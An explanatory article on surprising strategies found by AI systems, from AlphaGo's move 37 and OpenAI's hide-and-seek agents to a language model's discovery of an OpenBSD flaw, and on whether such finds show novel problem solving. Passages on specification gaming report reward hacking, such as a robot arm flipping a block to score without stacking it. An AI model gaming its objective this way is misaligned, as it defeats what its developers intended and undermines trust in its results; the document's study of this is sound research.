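# Unanticipated strategies found by AI systems as evidence of novel problem solving

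## What an unanticipated strategy is and how a system comes to find one

An AI system's strategy is unanticipated if its developers did not foresee it, whether or not they welcome it. Researchers have observed such strategies for decades, first in simulated evolution, later in game-playing programs, and now in language models that work on real software.

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the world champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Demis Hassabis (2026), who heads DeepMind, recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators first thought AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was a mistake. The move proved decisive, and AlphaGo won.

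Three years later, OpenAI had simulated agents play hide-and-seek in an arena with movable boxes and ramps. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes how the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. This worked because agents in the simulator could propel themselves whether or not they were standing on the ground.

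The third case comes from computer security. In 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a language model from the company Anthropic, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that an attacker could use the flaw to crash OpenBSD machines over a network. It was a zero-day vulnerability, which Anthropic defines as a flaw previously unknown to the software's developers. More such finds have followed, including one that Anthropic made with an internal research model and describes in *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026).

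### Generator, evaluator, repetition

The three systems are built very differently, but they all use the same loop. A generator proposes a candidate, which may be a move, a robot's gait or a guess about a bug. An evaluator, which may be a program, a rule or a person, scores the candidate. The scores determine which candidates survive or what the generator proposes next, and the loop repeats. In what follows, "search" means generating many candidates and keeping those that score well, by whatever method.

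Evolutionary search is the simplest form of the loop. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) reduces it to replication, variation and selection. To make a legged robot walk, for example, a program copies a data structure that describes the robot's controller, changes a few elements at random and runs the result. The evaluator, called a fitness function in this field, measures how far the robot gets before it falls. The controllers that take the robot farthest become the parents of the next generation. No part of the procedure contains any knowledge of walking. Some experiments have no fitness function, and selection depends on which digital organisms survive as they compete for processor time or storage space.

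In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that gains reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it. The generator is the agent's policy, the rule (usually a neural network) that turns what the agent observes into an action. After each batch of attempts, the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions with good results more likely. Unlike evolutionary search, which discards poor candidates, reinforcement learning typically keeps one policy and repeatedly makes small changes to it.

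Self-play is reinforcement learning in which an agent plays against versions of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. The hide-and-seek agents learned this way. Hiders received +1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker saw any of them, and seekers received the opposite. Neither side received a reward for touching a box or a ramp. Competition pushed them to use these objects, because each success on one side changed the problem the other side had to solve. The seekers began to ride boxes only after about 380 million games.

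AlphaGo ran the loop at two levels. In training, it first learned from games between human experts, then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself, scored by whether it won or lost. During a match, it ran a second, faster loop that searched through possible continuations. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* describes a "policy network" that selects moves and a "value network" that predicts the winner, and the program combined both with this search. The value network's learned prediction served as the score in place of the game's final result, because Go has about 10<sup>170</sup> possible board positions and no computer can play every line to its end.

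A language model is a neural network trained on a vast body of text to produce more text. It becomes a language-model agent when software lets it act. The model writes a command, the software runs it and returns the result, and the model continues from there. This software, called the harness, gives the model its tools, memory and instructions during a test.

Carlini and colleagues used a simple harness. They placed the program under test and its source code in a container cut off from the internet, and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability. In a typical run, the model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check. It then reported either that no bug existed or that it had found one, with a working demonstration. For flaws that corrupt memory, an existing tool named AddressSanitizer was a very reliable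 evaluator because it could distinguish real bugs from imagined ones. The researchers started many copies of the model on different files, and on OpenBSD they made about a thousand runs for less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but they point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could know beforehand which run would succeed.

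A harness can also contain a good deal of human knowledge. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch* (2026) describes a system that the security firm Forescout built around Claude models to examine networking software. The firm's researchers created 32 scanning rules from records of their earlier investigations. Conventional scanners used the rules to flag suspicious code, agents examined whether an attacker could reach it, and the system then ran the software to try to trigger the fault. Of 312 distinct candidates, 99 survived testing and review. The people who wrote the rules deserve some of the credit for those 99, though headlines about what "the AI" found tend to omit them.

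These methods now overlap. FunSearch, a DeepMind system for mathematical problems, works like evolutionary search, except that a language model rewrites the candidate programs, which older systems altered at random. One of its developers, Alex Novikov, told Dharna and colleagues that the models had no advanced knowledge of the problem, and he attributed the creativity to "hill climbing in the code space", meaning an accumulation of small improvements. *AgentGarten* (2026) returns to hide-and-seek, with one hider and one seeker, and uses a pretrained agent that reasons about what happened and revises how it plays. Such an agent quickly finds effective ways to use tools, without the long phase of blind trial and error in the 2019 experiment. But its training gave it general knowledge, which may well include descriptions of ramps and barricades, and possibly of the OpenAI experiment itself.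 A better generator shortens the search but makes it harder to know how much of the solution the system had at the start.

### Why a developer can write an objective without knowing its solutions

The rules of Go determine who has won, but they don't specify how to win, and players have been working on that for thousands of years. The same is true of every objective. The developer writes down a function J(s) that scores each strategy s. Which strategies score highly depends on J and the environment, and the developer relies on the search to find them. Reading the algorithm closely doesn't help much either. Lehman and colleagues point to a well-known result in theoretical computer science that nobody can predict the outcome of many programs without running them.

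Developers have a solution in mind, but the test they write usually accepts others too. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down, which raised that face without stacking the blocks. Satisfying the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome is called specification gaming, or reward hacking. The loophole can also lie in the environment, even when the reward is sensible. OpenAI said that its hide-and-seek agents found strategies "we did not know our environment supported".

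Loopholes and insights come from the same process. Krakovna and colleagues put the flipped block and move 37 on a single spectrum of unexpected solutions and concede that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds apart. Dharna and colleagues likewise hold that optimisation does not distinguish a brilliant insight from a clever loophole. In hide-and-seek, the researchers had predicted that the agents would chase, hide and build forts, but not that they would ride boxes, Quanta Magazine reports. The same training run, with one algorithm and one reward, produced both the forts and the riding.

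Surprise, then, depends on what people expected. Lehman and colleagues define it as an outcome that differs significantly from expectations and treat it as part of the experimenter's subjective experience. They also warn about hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once its outcome is known. The flipped block may seem obvious now, but the competent people who wrote that reward did not foresee it. There is little doubt that their surprise was sincere, but how much we can learn about the machine from it remains an open question.

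### From surprise to ability

When an AI system finds a strategy that nobody foresaw, many people conclude that the system can solve problems unlike those it was trained on. This inference is appealing because, if the developers did not put the solution in, the system seems to have worked it out for itself.

The starting point is designer surprise, which is novelty measured against what the developers expected, and their expectations reflect a small and accidental sample of what people know. A strategy that surprises its developers may lack historical novelty, which is novelty measured against everything people are known to have found before. It can also be missing from the human record but differ only trivially from material the system was trained on, in which case it has little novelty relative to training data. Even a strategy that is new by all these measures may be one success among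 thousands of attempts, in one environment and with one evaluator, whereas a system with an ability to solve new problems should be able to succeed again on the next problem.

Dharna and colleagues draw the inference most openly. They present 26 accounts of surprising behaviour as evidence in a dispute over whether a trained model can only interpolate between points in its training data. They conclude that AI systems, at least those driven by reward, can "invent new knowledge". They quote David Silver, one of AlphaGo's developers, who considers move 37 a clear example of computer creativity and describes self-play as millions of tiny discoveries stacked on top of one another. Lee Sedol, who had thought of AlphaGo as a calculator of probabilities, also came to call it creative.

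Carlini and colleagues make a narrower, more defensible claim. They argue that because a zero-day vulnerability was previously unknown, the model cannot have seen it in training, so its discovery "must be genuine". The argument answers the objection that the model merely remembered the bug, but it is weaker evidence that the method was new. The OpenBSD flaw arose from a missing range check together with an integer overflow, where a number grows too large for its storage and changes sign. Programmers have known both mistakes for decades, though combining them in that particular code was new. How strongly the find supports a claim of novel problem solving depends on how much one thinks combining known elements differs from inventing new ones.

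Hassabis partly accepts that unanticipated strategies are evidence of novel problem solving. He credits AlphaGo with finding new strategies rather than just imitating human experts, and the match in Seoul convinced him that the technology was ready for scientific problems. But he writes that "true original invention will require something more", and his test is whether a system could invent a game as deep and elegant as Go.

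The most direct evidence that a system can find a startling strategy while having very little general skill comes from the hide-and-seek researchers. They trained their agents further on five other tasks in the same kind of simulated world and compared them with agents that started from scratch and with agents previously rewarded only for reaching unfamiliar states. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both groups on three tasks. Another task was to build a shelter around a cylinder, which looks similar to what they had been doing for millions of games, but they learned it slightly more slowly than the agents that started from scratch. OpenAI concluded that the agents could move objects precisely within the game but could not use that skill elsewhere after a small amount of further training. These were small networks with no other training, so the result does not carry over to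 present language models.

Whether surprising finds reflect a general ability already matters for decisions about AI systems. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of what it could do with software flaws, and gave access to roughly 50 organisations. If such finds reflect a general ability, tests made of familiar tasks will understate what a model can do, and safeguards designed around foreseeable strategies will have gaps. If they mostly reflect a large search with a good evaluator, they will recur wherever someone can run many attempts and score them reliably, but they justify much less confidence about problems where that isn't possible.

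The evidence is often anecdotal. Schneier on Security describes the examples in the Mythos announcement as "a barrage of hair-raising anecdotes", and Lehman and colleagues call their own collection, 32 anecdotes chosen from 90 submissions, a "greatest hits". Such collections are open to a selection effect, the distortion caused by reporting striking successes but not the number of attempts. Puzzle benchmarks, such as the ARC-AGI series, are fixed sets of tasks designed so that remembered solutions do not help. They count failures as well as successes, but somebody has to decide in advance what a correct solution looks like.

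## Theories of novelty and the question of to whom a solution is new

Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist, drew the distinction that underlies most discussion of creativity in machines. In *The Creative Mind* (1990), she calls an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the mind that produces it, even if others have had it before. She calls it historically creative if, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. A schoolchild who works out one of Euclid's proofs unaided is psychologically creative but not historically creative, because the proof has been known for more than two thousand years. Boden treats the psychological notion as the basic one, because a historically creative idea must also be new to whoever has it.

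King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes BACON, an early program that recovered forms of well-known scientific laws by searching measurements for constant ratios, products and differences. King thinks the program mattered because it showed that part of scientific discovery consists of explicit steps that a machine can carry out, which would be just as true if the laws had been unknown. He credits Adam, a laboratory robot he helped to build, as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own, through cycles of hypothesis and experiment on yeast.

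Boden also sorts creativity by how the idea comes about. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way. Exploratory creativity finds new ideas within a structured space, such as a style of painting or the rules of a game. Transformational creativity changes the rules that define the space, which makes previously impossible ideas possible. The OpenBSD flaw is an example of combination, since it involved two familiar programming mistakes, and a new strategy in Go is exploration, since the rules of Go stay the same. Clear transformations by machines are much harder to find. King considers it an unresolved challenge for a machine to change its own representational language and invent concepts that its designers never specified, though Douglas Lenat's programs AM and EURISKO attempted this in the 1970s and 1980s. The category is also hard to apply, because a program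 that rewrites its own rules still moves within the larger space of everything it could rewrite them into, so the same change may count as transformation to one person and exploration to another.

### New situations and new solutions

François Chollet, who designed the first ARC puzzles, focuses more on ability than on ideas. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines generalisation as the ability to handle situations or tasks unlike those met before. System-centric generalisation covers situations new to the system, while developer-aware generalisation covers situations new to both the system and its developer. The two are the same if the developer is counted as part of the system.

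The difference matters because developers can put their own knowledge into a program. In the 1960s, the program ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Its developer knew what such puzzles looked like and could work out the abstract solution himself, so in Chollet's view the human had solved the test. He argues more generally that experimenters can produce any level of skill at a given task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, which tells us that they can learn other things too. We cannot assume this of a machine that acquired its skill another way.

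Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. What counts is how hard the generalisation is across a given scope of tasks, in relation to the prior knowledge and experience that the system needs for it. He also grades generalisation by reach:

- A program that plays noughts and crosses by going through every possible position does not generalise at all, since nothing in the game is uncertain for it.
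- Local generalisation copes with new examples of a known task, as when a classifier recognises cats in photographs it has not seen.
- Broad generalisation covers a whole family of related tasks, including situations its creators could not have foreseen. Chollet's example is a robot that can walk into any kitchen and make coffee.
- Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones. In 2019 he knew of no examples outside biology.

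These definitions concern new situations, whereas an unanticipated strategy is a new solution. The hide-and-seek agents had played hundreds of millions of games in the same kind of arena before they began to ride boxes. They found a new solution to a familiar situation, which is not generalisation in either of Chollet's senses. OpenAI later gave the agents transfer tasks, which came closer to testing what he means by generalisation, and the results were modest.

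One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue replying to Chollet, doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but accepts that such efficiency is a manifestation of it. The doubt has some force for discovery, because a search that took billions of attempts could settle an open problem and still score badly on efficiency.

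### Novelty for an observer

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, make the question "new to whom?" part of the definition. They consider a system that produces a sequence of artefacts, such as designs, programs or game strategies, and an observer who tries to predict them. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artefact T after seeing the first t artefacts, and let E stand for the average over chance. The system shows novelty if, for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ > T with

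E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

However much the observer has seen, something harder to predict is still to come. The system is learnable if, whenever t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Seeing more of the past makes any given later artefact easier to predict. A system is open-ended for that observer if it satisfies both conditions.

A television that shows random noise illustrates why Hughes and colleagues require both novelty and learnability. Once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise, it never becomes less predictable, so it isn't novel. If somebody keeps switching the set to arbitrary new kinds of noise, the output is novel but not learnable, because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one. The observer matters just as much. Hughes and colleagues imagine a machine that designs aircraft. A mouse could learn nothing from the designs, a student of aerospace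 engineering would find them both new and instructive, and a superintelligent alien might find nothing new in them.

"Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" classes AlphaGo as open-ended for human players. AlphaGo made moves that professionals thought improbable, people who studied its games improved, and further training produced strategies that beat even those players. However, a system can stop producing much novelty, as AdA, an agent that learned in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants, did after about a month of training.

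The definition applies to a stream of artefacts, so it cannot be used to decide whether a single surprising find was new. The observer also chooses which features are worth predicting, and this choice replaces a separate measure of interest. Hughes and colleagues require the observer to fix the error measure in advance, without knowledge of the system, because otherwise almost anything could count as open-ended. People who report surprises rarely meet this requirement, because they seldom write down what they expected.

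### Three yardsticks and a tenth dimension

Three measures of novelty matter for unanticipated strategies, and each uses a different observer. A strategy is a designer surprise if the developer failed to predict it. It is historically novel, which is Boden's historical creativity, if an observer who knew everything people had found before would not have predicted it. It is novel relative to training data if an observer who knew exactly what went into the system's training would not have predicted it, which is the nearest equivalent of Boden's psychological creativity.

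Each of these standards of novelty is hard to apply. Developers usually report what they expected after the system has found its solution. A claim of historical novelty fails if someone finds the solution in an earlier paper. Outsiders can seldom inspect a large language model's training data, and even with full access they would have to decide how different a solution must be from that data to count as new.

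The physicist Mario Krenn's program MELVIN shows how much the answers can differ. According to his own account, printed by Dharna and colleagues, in 2014 he wrote a simulator of quantum-optics experiments that encoded how each element in his laboratory, such as a laser, beam splitter or hologram, transforms light. The program assembled elements at random on a virtual table, computed the resulting quantum state and reported the state if it had the right kind of entanglement. Entangled photons have linked properties, and the dimension of the entanglement is roughly the number of linked alternatives. If two photons can both be red, both green or both blue, their entanglement has three dimensions.

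Krenn gave the program two crystals, each able to produce one such three-dimensional pair. Every alternative for one pair could combine with every alternative for the other, so he took 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions to be the limit. When he came back a week later, the program had found a state with 10.

It took Krenn and his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, several days to understand why. Krenn had assumed that each crystal would produce one pair. In the program's arrangement, either the first crystal or the second produced all the photons, and the two possibilities were in superposition. Photons from one crystal followed paths that made them appear to have passed through both. The crystal of origin thus became another property that could be entangled. Zou, Wang and Mandel had pioneered this technique in 1991, but Krenn did not know about it.

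*Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* (Krenn, Erhard and Zeilinger, 2020) reports that a standard setup with 15 elements, and 120 choices for each, allows about 10<sup>31</sup> configurations. The program's objective was to find states with different entanglement structures, not to reach a tenth dimension. In roughly 50,000 hours of processor time it found 21 such states, 20 of which stayed within the limit of nine dimensions. The 1991 technique was not in the program's toolbox and no rule explicitly allowed it, but the permitted elements could form an interferometer that used it implicitly.

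Measured against the designer's expectations, the result was a very clear surprise, because the program exceeded the number Krenn had in mind. Whether it was new to the human record depends on what counts as the solution. The technique was more than twenty years old, but Krenn says that nobody had connected it with this regime of entanglement. Comparison with training data hardly applies, because MELVIN did not learn from a body of examples. *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022) describes it as heavily based on random search, and identifies its learning component as a growing toolbox, in which the program stored useful setups to reuse as parts.

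People did much of the remaining work. One result out of 21 prompted several days of discussion because Krenn had mistakenly expected a limit of nine, an expectation the program had no information about. He and his colleagues then extended the technique to many other cases by hand. They also noticed that the number of ways to combine photon sources grew as 1, 1, 6, 6240, a sequence already known from graph theory. This led them to describe quantum experiments as graphs, and MELVIN's successor, THESEUS, uses these graphs to replace random search with a more directed method.

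### Why the date of a discovery says little about the discoverer

A smaller case from game theory shows another way that standards of novelty can disagree. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. When the game is repeated, players can punish and reward each other. Ordinary learning agents tended to betray each other continually. Dharna and colleagues recount how researchers then built LOLA, whose agents consider how their actions will change what the opponent learns. To the researchers' surprise, these agents arrived at tit-for-tat, the well-known strategy of cooperating first and betraying only an opponent who has betrayed.

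M-FOS, a method from 2022, dropped LOLA's explicit model of the opponent. Its agents discovered extortion, a strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson had described only in 2012. An extortioner chooses its responses so that its gain over the payoff for mutual betrayal is always a fixed multiple of the opponent's. The opponent can still raise its score by cooperating, but this raises the extortioner's score more.

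Dharna and colleagues point out that M-FOS had no prior knowledge of the strategy, and would have been credited with discovering it if the experiment had been run before people found it. They are right, and the agents, the training and the resulting behaviour would have been the same in either case. Historical novelty in any field depends partly on what other people had already done, so a rediscovery can be as good evidence of problem-solving ability as a discovery, provided that the system did not already have the answer.

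That condition is easy to check for agents trained from scratch, as these were, but not for a language model trained on much of the internet. With such models, historical novelty becomes useful again, as in Carlini and colleagues' argument about zero-day vulnerabilities. Their OpenBSD case is almost the reverse of M-FOS, because the model found a flaw that was missing from the human record, but the researchers had asked it to find one.

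### Can a trained model only interpolate?

Some critics hold that a trained model can only interpolate between points in its training data. Whether this is true depends on what interpolation means. In the strictest sense a new example is an interpolation if it is a weighted average of training examples. It must then lie within the range of those examples on every feature. With N training examples and d independent features, the probability of that is

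((N − 1)/(N + 1))<sup>d</sup>.

A small grey image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features. For N = 1,000, the formula gives a probability of about two in a billion, and being a weighted average is an even stricter requirement. Real pixels are not independent, so the figure is only an illustration, but it shows why a model that handles new images correctly need not be averaging old ones in this sense.

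Defenders of the claim can reply that models interpolate between learned features, which are far fewer than pixels. This version is more plausible and much harder to refute, because a great deal of human discovery also recombines existing ideas. King recalls that in 1986 Don Swanson connected separate literatures on fish oil, blood viscosity and Raynaud's syndrome, a circulatory disorder. Every part of his hypothesis was already in print, but the hypothesis was new because no publication had directly linked fish oil to the syndrome. If such recombination counts as interpolation, then being limited to interpolation does not rule out historical novelty.

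Dharna and colleagues answer the critics by pointing to reinforcement learning, in which a reward can favour a strategy that has no human precedent, so training need not stay close to known examples. This is a good reply, but it only partly addresses the critics' claim. That claim is most plausible for a model fitted to a fixed dataset, and an agent in self-play produces new data as it learns.

Hughes and colleagues partly agree with the critics about models trained on fixed collections of data. They argue that if a model has learned the distribution of its training data, an observer can in principle learn it too, and the model's output will then eventually stop surprising that observer. The argument still allows for a single new result, and they name two ways around it. Developers retrain models on new data, and a model's output also depends on the text in its prompt, which can help it recombine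 concepts if something outside the model checks the results. The premise also fits present models less well than it did in 2024. Dharna and colleagues describe these models as learning from internet text first and then acquiring skills such as mathematics and coding through reinforcement learning.

### What repeated generation and checking can reach

Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, ask what a system can discover if it generates candidates, checks them, keeps those that pass and retrains on what it has kept. They write K for the set of valid results, for instance all correct proofs in some field, and Q<sub>t</sub>(k) for the probability that a single candidate in round t is the result k. Each round produces N candidates. Suppose that K is finite and that the system starts with no false results in its store. They prove that it will eventually find every member of K, with probability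 1, under four conditions:

- It never loses a valid result that it has kept.
- For every result k that stays undiscovered, the chances of generating it in each round add up to infinity: Σ<sub>t</sub> [1 − (1 − Q<sub>t</sub>(k))<sup>N</sup>] = ∞.
- The checker accepts any undiscovered valid result that comes up with at least some fixed probability above zero.
- The checker never accepts an invalid result.

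The second condition matters most. A result with a steady one-in-a-million chance per round will eventually appear, but if its chance shrinks fast enough from round to round, it may never appear. The theorem gives no useful bound on how long a result takes to appear.

If retraining never enlarges the set of things the generator can produce, the system will never find anything outside the set it started with. Taken literally, this hardly restricts a language model that gives every string of text some tiny probability. Avestimehr and colleagues therefore use the term "effective support" for what a generator produces with non-negligible probability within the available computing budget. MELVIN's tenth dimension was within the program's reach from the beginning because the permitted elements could produce it, although Krenn had expected it to be impossible.

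Retraining can make the reachable set smaller in practice. In the simplest version of Avestimehr and colleagues' model, a kept result gains a fixed advantage over an undiscovered one in every round, so the relative probability of the undiscovered result falls exponentially. With some positive probability, the system then never finds that result, even though it could have at the start. They show that tying each update to a fixed base distribution, such as the original pretrained model, prevents this by keeping every probability within a constant factor of its base value. However, this doesn't let the system produce anything that the base could not.

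Checking becomes harder as discovery proceeds. Let M be the probability that a candidate is valid and new, U the probability that it is invalid, r the rate at which the checker accepts new valid candidates and δ the rate at which it wrongly accepts invalid ones. While repeated finds within a round are rare, the number of false results accepted for each genuine discovery is about

δU / (rM).

Suppose that half of all candidates are invalid, and that the checker passes 1% of those and every valid one. If one candidate in ten is new and valid, the system accepts one invalid result for every twenty new valid ones. If only one in a thousand is new and valid, the system accepts five invalid results for each new valid one, using the same checker. This is much less of a worry in formal mathematics, where a proof assistant can mechanically exclude invalid proofs, than in chemistry, where experiments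 can give misleading results.

Finally, they derive how many candidates a system needs to make D distinct discoveries. If the j-th most common result among its accepted valid candidates has a share proportional to j<sup>−α</sup>, with α > 1, this number grows as D<sup>α</sup>. With α = 2, ten times as many discoveries require about a hundred times as many candidates. The law also assumes that the system keeps producing valid candidates at some minimum rate and that the checker keeps accepting them. Human experts can help by steering the generator, checking its output or adding their own candidates, and steering can also lead the system to results it would not have produced alone.

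Avestimehr and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems are conditional results about a simplified model. They do not model how neural networks change in training, and nobody has shown that discoveries in a given field follow the assumed distribution. They also treat each discovery as a separate item in a predefined space, which they acknowledge leaves out conceptual reframing. Boden's transformational creativity largely consists of such reframing, so the theorems neither establish it nor rule it out.

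## Case reports from games: move 37 and other strategies that experts had not played

The best-known unanticipated strategies come from games. They are also some of the best documented, because game records include every move and the rules determine who won. DeepMind published the design of an earlier version of AlphaGo in enough detail to show how such a program can arrive at a move like move 37.

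### How AlphaGo chose its moves

*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues) describes the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, five months before the match with Lee Sedol. Its policy network learned from 28.4 million positions in 160,000 games between high-ranking players on an internet Go server. For any position, the network gives each legal move a probability that such a player would choose it. On another million positions held back for testing, it correctly predicted the player's move 57% of the time.

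To train the value network, which predicts the winner, the team first improved a copy of the policy network through self-play until it beat the original in more than 80% of games. The value network then learned from 30 million positions, each taken from a different game that the copy had played against itself. When the team had earlier trained it on many positions from each human game, the network memorised the results.

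Tree search combines the two networks. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows a path through possible continuations. In every position s along the way, it takes the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q(s, a) is the average result of earlier simulations that went through the move, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. P(s, a) is the move's prior from the policy network. N(s, a) is the number of times the search has visited the move, and N is the total for all moves in that position. The constant c, which is 5 in the paper, controls how much the program explores. At the end of the path, the program averages the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game, then updates Q for each move on the path. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

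The priors came from the original network, which imitated human players, even though the self-play copy was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues presume that the original worked better inside the search because people consider a more diverse range of promising moves. Imitation of human play therefore determined which moves AlphaGo searched first, and self-play strongly influenced how it evaluated them.

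An invented example shows how an unlikely move can get through. Suppose that one natural-looking move has a prior of 0.3 and an average value of 0.10, equivalent to a 55% chance of winning. A strange move has a prior of 0.0001, and its value starts at 0 because no simulation has tried it. If we ignore all other moves, every simulation goes to the natural move until

5 × 0.0001 × √N > 0.10 + 5 × 0.3 × √N / (1 + N).

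The search first tries the strange move after about 46,000 simulations. If the move then looks poor, with a value of 0, the search won't return to it until about 172,000 simulations. But if its value is 0.30 and stays there as the search tries the opponent's replies, nearly every further simulation goes to the strange move. After roughly another 46,000 simulations, it has more visits than its rival, so AlphaGo plays it.

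The result is very sensitive to the estimated value of the natural move. If that value were 0, the strange move would get its first visit after 3,000 simulations. If it were −0.10, the first visit would come after about 200. A program therefore begins to examine unconventional moves much sooner when it rates no conventional move as good.

Real searches were more complicated. AlphaGo adjusted the policy network's probabilities before using them as priors, and it kept the relevant part of the tree from one turn to the next, so a move could already have visits when the search for that turn began. The version that played Lee Sedol may also have used different constants. But AlphaGo could easily run tens of thousands of simulations, since one processor thread could play about 1,000 quick games a second from an empty board and the distributed version had 1,202 processors.

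Search contributed a great deal to AlphaGo's strength. The policy network alone had an Elo rating of 1517, while the full program on a single machine reached 2890. On this scale, a 230-point lead means winning about 79% of games.

*Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (2017), a blog post based on the published design, argues that the move must have had a very high action value to overcome its low prior, and that this value must have come from self-play. The quick simulated games used a policy trained on human moves, so they were unlikely to favour it. This reconstruction is plausible, though the quick games could also have favoured the move by chance. The post adds that a second AlphaGo trained in the same way might never have explored such moves in self-play, and so might not have played move 37. If so, move 37 is evidence of what this kind of training can produce, but not of how reliably.

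### One in ten thousand

After the match, Google reported that move 37 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. Fan Hui, quoted by Google Arts & Culture, attributes this figure to AlphaGo's own calculations, but he also claims that no experienced human would ever have played the move. An estimate of 1 in 10,000 does not justify that claim. Google reported the same AlphaGo estimate for a move that a human did play, Lee Sedol's move 78 in the fourth game, the only one he won.

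The figure is a prediction, learned from human games, of how likely a person would be to play the move. It is not a count of how often players chose otherwise in similar positions, and nobody can check such a small probability against a single position. It also doesn't measure how good the move is.

Such improbable moves are not rare when taken together. There were about 325 empty points on the board at move 37, and most of them would not have interested a strong player. If 100 legal moves each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, people would play one of them 1% of the time. If the same were true on every turn of a 150-move game, about 78% of games would contain at least one. Most of these moves would be mistakes. Demis Hassabis argues in Google Arts & Culture that anyone can play an original move by playing at random, so a creative move must also be effective.

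Move 37 was remarkable because it was both improbable and strong. It was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opposing stone to press it down towards the edge. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, David Silver explains that players learn to make this move only on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. The move also surprised AlphaGo's developers. Marc Lanctot, who watched from DeepMind's London office, recalls that the colleague explaining the game to the group paused, taken aback, and that they spent the next hour or two wondering what AlphaGo's plan could be.

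Silver regards the idea behind move 37 as new to human knowledge of the game. His evidence is what teachers taught and how experts reacted, which is good evidence about accepted practice but weaker evidence that nobody had tried the move in a comparable position. AlphaGo's policy network provides an unusual way to measure novelty relative to training data, because it was trained on human games to predict the next move. By that measure, move 37 was very far from the human examples. But AlphaGo had also trained on its own games, where fifth-line shoulder hits may have been common.

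### Moves that experts had learned to avoid

AlphaGo Zero, a successor that learned through self-play without human games, removes much of this uncertainty. Go players memorise joseki, standard sequences of play in the corners that people have refined over a very long time. Silver recounts that during 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero discovered all the joseki that people played, then dropped some of them in favour of its own variations, which top players now study and use. As with the rediscovered strategies in the prisoner's dilemma, the system had no examples to copy, so finding the joseki is evidence of problem solving even though people already knew them. Its own variations show that it also went beyond the human solutions.

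*Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) describes a new strategy that changed a known sequence only slightly. A player can invade a corner at the 3-3 point, three lines from each edge, and secure territory at once. Experts had long considered this a bad idea early in the game because the textbook sequence gives the opponent too much influence over the rest of the board. AlphaGo invaded early but left out the last exchanges of the sequence, so it took the corner while giving the opponent much less influence. In another game it placed six stones along the second line, despite a Go proverb that playing there leads to defeat, and went on to gain a winning advantage. Professionals soon tried some of its ideas. Kim Jiseok, one of the best players in Korea, used AlphaGo's version of another corner sequence in a tournament game and won.

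Human players could easily have thought of these moves. They had a rule against them, and the rule was usually right.

In 2017 the program Libratus beat leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em. Noam Brown, who led its development, told an interviewer that people usually bet between a quarter of the pot and the whole pot, occasionally a little more. Libratus would sometimes bet about $10,000 into a pot of $100 or $200. A professional with the second-best possible hand might then spend five minutes wondering whether the program was bluffing. The professionals lost even though the developers gave them a record each evening of every hand the program had held, which poker players almost never get to see.

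Many bad players already made such overbets for no good reason, according to Brown, which was partly why good players had ignored them. Libratus introduced a way of choosing when to overbet, with the right mixture of strong hands and bluffs, and overbets later became much more common in high-stakes games. The program probably relied less on neural networks than Dharna and colleagues imply by calling it neural-network-based. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) cites Libratus's victory as an achievement of counterfactual regret minimisation, in which a program plays against itself and shifts towards the actions that would have worked better.

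Diplodocus, which Meta AI introduced in 2022, plays a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players cannot talk to each other. Players control European powers before the First World War and must infer each other's intentions from their moves. Germany is traditionally a land power, but Diplodocus built mainly fleets at the start and attacked Scandinavia, which left its border with France weakly defended. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on a related Meta system, says this was extremely effective. Most French players could have attacked but didn't, because they didn't see Germany's fleets as a threat.

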